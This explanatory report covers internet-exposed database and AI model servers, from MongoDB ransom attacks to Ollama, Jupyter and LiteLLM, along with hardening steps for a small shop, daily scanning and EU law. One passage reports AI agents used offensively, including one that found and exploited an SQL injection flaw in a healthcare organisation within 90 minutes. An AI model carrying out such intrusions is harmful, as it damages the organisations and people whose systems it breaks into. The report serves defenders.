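In early 2017 attackers hijacked more than 33,000 open MongoDB databases, wiped them and left ransom notes, according to SecurityWeek. A second wave followed that September. Avery (2017) quotes a researcher who said that the hacked databases "were running with default settings". MongoDB 3.6 then made local-only listening the default everywhere (MongoDB, *Bind to localhost by default*). TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) said this version would end the problem.

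In *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, a report for the security company Flare, Morag (2026) counted more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet in January 2026. About 3,100 had no access restrictions, and 1,416 of those contained a ransom note in place of the data.

Earlier counts were much higher. DBTA's *No Need to Feel Insecure with MongoDB* mentions about 40,000 insecurely configured databases in 2015, and *Database security and defaults* quotes a headline from the time of the ransom attacks that put the number still vulnerable at 99,000. The fall to 3,100 is encouraging, but the counts can't be compared directly because they come from different teams that may have defined "vulnerable" differently. The ransom attacks also gave owners a strong reason to secure their databases, whatever version they ran.

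Over three months, Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing such images, that undid the new default by configuring MongoDB to accept connections from every address. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. As with Ollama's official container, the setting is harmless until someone publishes the container's port.

MongoDB's change also added no password, so the default stops protecting the database once an operator opens it to another machine. Ollama starts with the same local-only setting and has the same weakness, which helps explain how tens of thousands of its servers can be open at a time. Jupyter's token is a stronger default because it still protects the server after an operator opens it to a network.

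A model server could combine the two. It would accept requests from its own machine without a login, which protects little there, but it wouldn't listen on any other address until the operator had set a key or explicitly declined one. Ray's newest version comes close, since it won't start a cluster from the command line until the engineer makes that choice.

### Friction, and users who switch protection off

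Software makers object that requiring a login breaks things that used to work. In December 2016, Jupyter's login token broke a plug-in for the text editor Emacs. Necromuralist (2016), in *How Do You Disable Authentication*, went back to an older version of Jupyter and asked how to turn the login off. Others had the same question. Karl and colleagues point to a Stack Overflow question with over 80,000 views, where one answer called removing the password "very unsafe" and then explained how to do it.

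Some users who disable the login do end up no safer than before, and more annoyed. But the 80,000 views are not a count of open servers, because many of those readers ran notebooks that only their own machine could reach. People who look up how to disable a login have already noticed it, and a default mainly protects those who haven't, including anyone who copied a command without reading it.

The friction also depends on how well the maker designs the change. Jupyter removed most of it by passing the token to the browser. A maker can also test popular plug-ins before the release and make the safe way of opening a server as short as the unsafe one. According to a request on MongoDB's issue tracker, the release notes initially explained how to reopen the database to the network without telling readers to create a username and password beforehand. An engineer whose application had stopped working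 after the upgrade could have followed those instructions and exposed the database without a password.

Warnings are easier for software makers to add than secure defaults, but there is little evidence that they work. All eight copies of the notebook program Polynote in the 2021 scan were open, despite a prominent warning on its download page. Karl and colleagues point out that the warning may have persuaded many other users to keep their copies off the internet, and the scan couldn't have counted those copies.

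A program's maker is much better placed to add a missing login than the engineer who installs it. But the maker can't stop someone from making a storage folder public or pasting a key into a notebook.

### What cloud companies can see

A researcher who finds an open server often can't tell whose it is, but the cloud company renting out the machine knows which customer it bills. Karl and colleagues therefore gave the large cloud companies lists of their affected machines. For the other servers, they tried to find a contact address in the encryption certificate.

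A few cloud companies could reach many of the owners of open servers. Five networks belonging to Amazon, Alibaba, DigitalOcean and Google held 2,249 of the 4,221 open servers, or 53 per cent. A cloud company can block all incoming connections to a new machine until the customer permits them, and warn a customer whose firewall rule lets the whole internet reach a port that model servers commonly use.

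A hosting company can't tell whether a customer left a server open on purpose, and if it blocked every open server, it would lose customers who run public demonstrations. Warning the customer is the reasonable middle course, though it works only if someone reads the warning. Hosting companies also can't help with home computers, which make up a large share of exposed Ollama servers.

### Securing the furniture shop, cheapest steps first

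The shop's engineer has one free day, so the steps below start with those that prevent the most harm for the least work. This order is a judgement based on the attacks in the earlier sections, since nobody has measured the benefit of each step.

The engineer sets the cloud firewall to block all incoming connections except those to the website, and reaches the other machines through a virtual private network. This stops outsiders from using the model server, opening the notebook or exploiting a flaw in the gateway. It doesn't protect the folder of chats, because the storage service is always reachable from the internet, and it doesn't stop the engineer from downloading a malicious model file.

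The engineer makes the folder private, cancels old links and deletes the card numbers. Strangers can then no longer copy the chats or add poisoned ones, but anyone who holds the storage key still can.

LiteLLM's experience shows that engineers should revoke any key that has ever been in a notebook, a repository or a chatbot conversation. They should also use temporary credentials where the cloud company offers them, and set a spending limit on the account with the commercial model provider. An old leaked key is then useless, and a thief with a new one can run up only a limited bill. An intruder on the gateway can still read the provider's key while it is in use.

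Engineers can load only a model's weights by choosing its safetensors version and leaving `trust_remote_code` off. This takes seconds and stops the most common ways for a model file to run code. It does not protect against a malicious Python package such as LiteLLM 1.107.0.

**Services inside the network should also require logins.** The notebook keeps its token, the gateway gets a long random master key, and a proxy in front of vLLM forwards only requests for text. If the firewall fails or an intruder gets into one machine, the next machine still requires a credential. A flaw in the login code defeats this protection, as LiteLLM's database error did.

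**Updating the programs** closes known flaws such as Ollama's memory leak. This step comes late in the section because an update doesn't close a server that is open by design. More than 95,000 of the MongoDB servers in Morag's count had at least one known vulnerability, but most of these vulnerabilities would let an attacker do little more than crash the program. Morag considers the 3,100 unrestricted servers the real problem.

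Updating quickly also carries a risk. The malicious LiteLLM release was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new packages would have avoided it. The engineer can reasonably wait a day to update programs that the internet can't reach, but should update the website's software as soon as its maker fixes a serious flaw.

The engineer should also give each of the five programs its own narrow role and keep a backup that none of them can delete. Separating the roles takes the most work of any step and may take more than a day. It only limits the damage after the other steps have failed. The backup does the same for a ransom attack like those on MongoDB, although the attacker would still have a copy of the data.

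### Checks that run without anyone remembering

Settings drift. A colleague needs access for an afternoon, someone widens a firewall rule, and nobody narrows it again.

The shop can catch some of these mistakes in its build process, the automated steps that turn new code into a running program. Besides searching for keys, the build can reject a change that publishes a container's port on every address, makes a storage folder public, adds a pickle file or gives a role full permissions. Each rule takes a few lines to write and applies to every change, whether a person or an AI agent made it. But the build checks only settings that the engineer keeps in files, so it misses a firewall rule that someone edits by hand on the cloud company's website.

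A scheduled program on an outside machine covers that gap by trying to connect to each of the shop's addresses and raising an alarm if anything except the website responds. Morag recommends such scans to every MongoDB operator and describes a small company that might have benefited. A security test found that two of its 12 MongoDB databases were exposed and already held ransom notes.

Commercial scanners can miss most open servers. Karl and colleagues tried two leading products on their 18 deliberately open servers, and one flagged five while the other flagged three. The second scan was so slow that intruders took over several of the servers before it finished. Those products may have improved since 2021, but engineers can test their organization's own programs without them, by sending a harmless request without a credential and checking that it is refused.

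The check also has to run often. In the same study, an intruder took over the Hadoop decoy within an hour and the Jupyter Notebook decoy after two days. Owners were much slower to act, and more than half of the 4,221 open servers were still open four weeks later. Only 139 had gained protection while staying online. A scan every three months would leave plenty of time for an attack, so the shop should run its check daily and after every change to the network.

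### The UK agency's judgement of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model search for weaknesses and exploit them. Their makers intended them for organisations to test their own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers used, and judged that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

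This is strong support for doing the basics, from an agency that hears about attacks across many industries, but neither Martin nor Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, says how many attacks there were or how many each measure would have stopped. The agency's idea of good practice is also demanding. It includes "zero trust", which means checking every request even if it comes from inside the network, and the careful use of technical controls throughout an organisation. The furniture shop would meet that standard only after completing the list above, if at all.

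The agency warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected API in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Johnson reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker told an AI agent little more than to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw. If the flaw was in a public website, a firewall in front of the database wouldn't have helped, and "good practice" would have meant writing safer code.

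The judgement covers past attacks and may not hold for long. On 1 December the agency described a significant step up in AI's hacking ability, after two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test, which contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the resulting advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. A server that strangers can't reach is fairly safe even from undiscovered flaws, which is another reason to restrict network access first.

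### Binding law and voluntary advice

European Union law requires some of these measures. A company's duties depend on whether it makes software, runs it or handles personal data.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has to comply | Does it cover Ollama's free program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Starts on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No, unless it is part of such a system |
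| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding since 11 September 2026 | Makers of commercial software and devices | Probably |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product security | Starts on 11 December 2027 | The same makers | Probably |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 32 | Binding since May 2018 | Organisations that handle personal data | No, but it covers companies that process such data with it |
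| NIST profile for generative AI | Advice | Nobody | Its makers can choose to follow it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Advice | Nobody | Its makers can choose to follow it |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system behaves, including by poisoning its training data. High-risk systems include those that companies use to choose job applicants or assess people's credit. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU's lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, it now starts in August 2028. A furniture shop's support chatbot isn't high-risk, so Article 15 will not apply to it. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the models themselves.

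The Cyber Resilience Act matters more for open servers because it applies to makers. Since September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, including ones that put malicious code into a product. The LiteLLM release of October 2026 looks like such an incident, assuming the company sells its software in the EU.

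From December 2027 the Act will also require products to have a secure default configuration and suitable protection against unauthorised access. Its definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for behaviour the maker intended. That would have made Anyscale's position on Ray harder to defend. It is not yet settled whether listening only on localhost will count as secure enough. There is a good argument that Ollama's ordinary installation will meet the requirement, and a weaker one for its container command.

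Open-source software faces lighter rules. A volunteer who gives a program away and makes no money from it has no duties under the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects companies rely on count as "stewards". They need a security policy and have some reporting duties, but authorities can't fine them. The lighter rules don't apply to a company that uses a free program to sell something else, because the Act treats that as commercial activity. Ollama gives its program away but also sells a cloud service that works through it, so it probably counts as an ordinary maker, though no court has yet ruled on a case like this.

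If the shop has customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation already applies to it. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and current technology, and gives encryption, replacing names with invented identifiers, and regular testing as examples. A small shop could argue that it doesn't need five separate roles, but it could hardly defend leaving customers' chats in a public folder. Fines can reach 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Whoever handles the data is responsible for securing it, so a shop that leaks chats through an open Ollama server can't pass that responsibility on to Ollama.

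The two remaining documents are advice and become binding only if a contract or law refers to them, though a large customer may well insist on such a contract term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-218A, its secure-development profile for generative AI, in July 2024. It extends a general secure-software framework, which already recommends secure default settings, to tasks such as protecting weights and checking training data. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to retirement.

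These documents are useful checklists for a company with a security team, but the furniture shop would get less from them. Appel observes that NIST's and similar frameworks require a high level of training, which companies often lack. Appel proposes adding a security section to the documentation that accompanies a model, where an engineer might see it. However, Appel also cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models examined had such documentation, so this advice would not reach many engineers.
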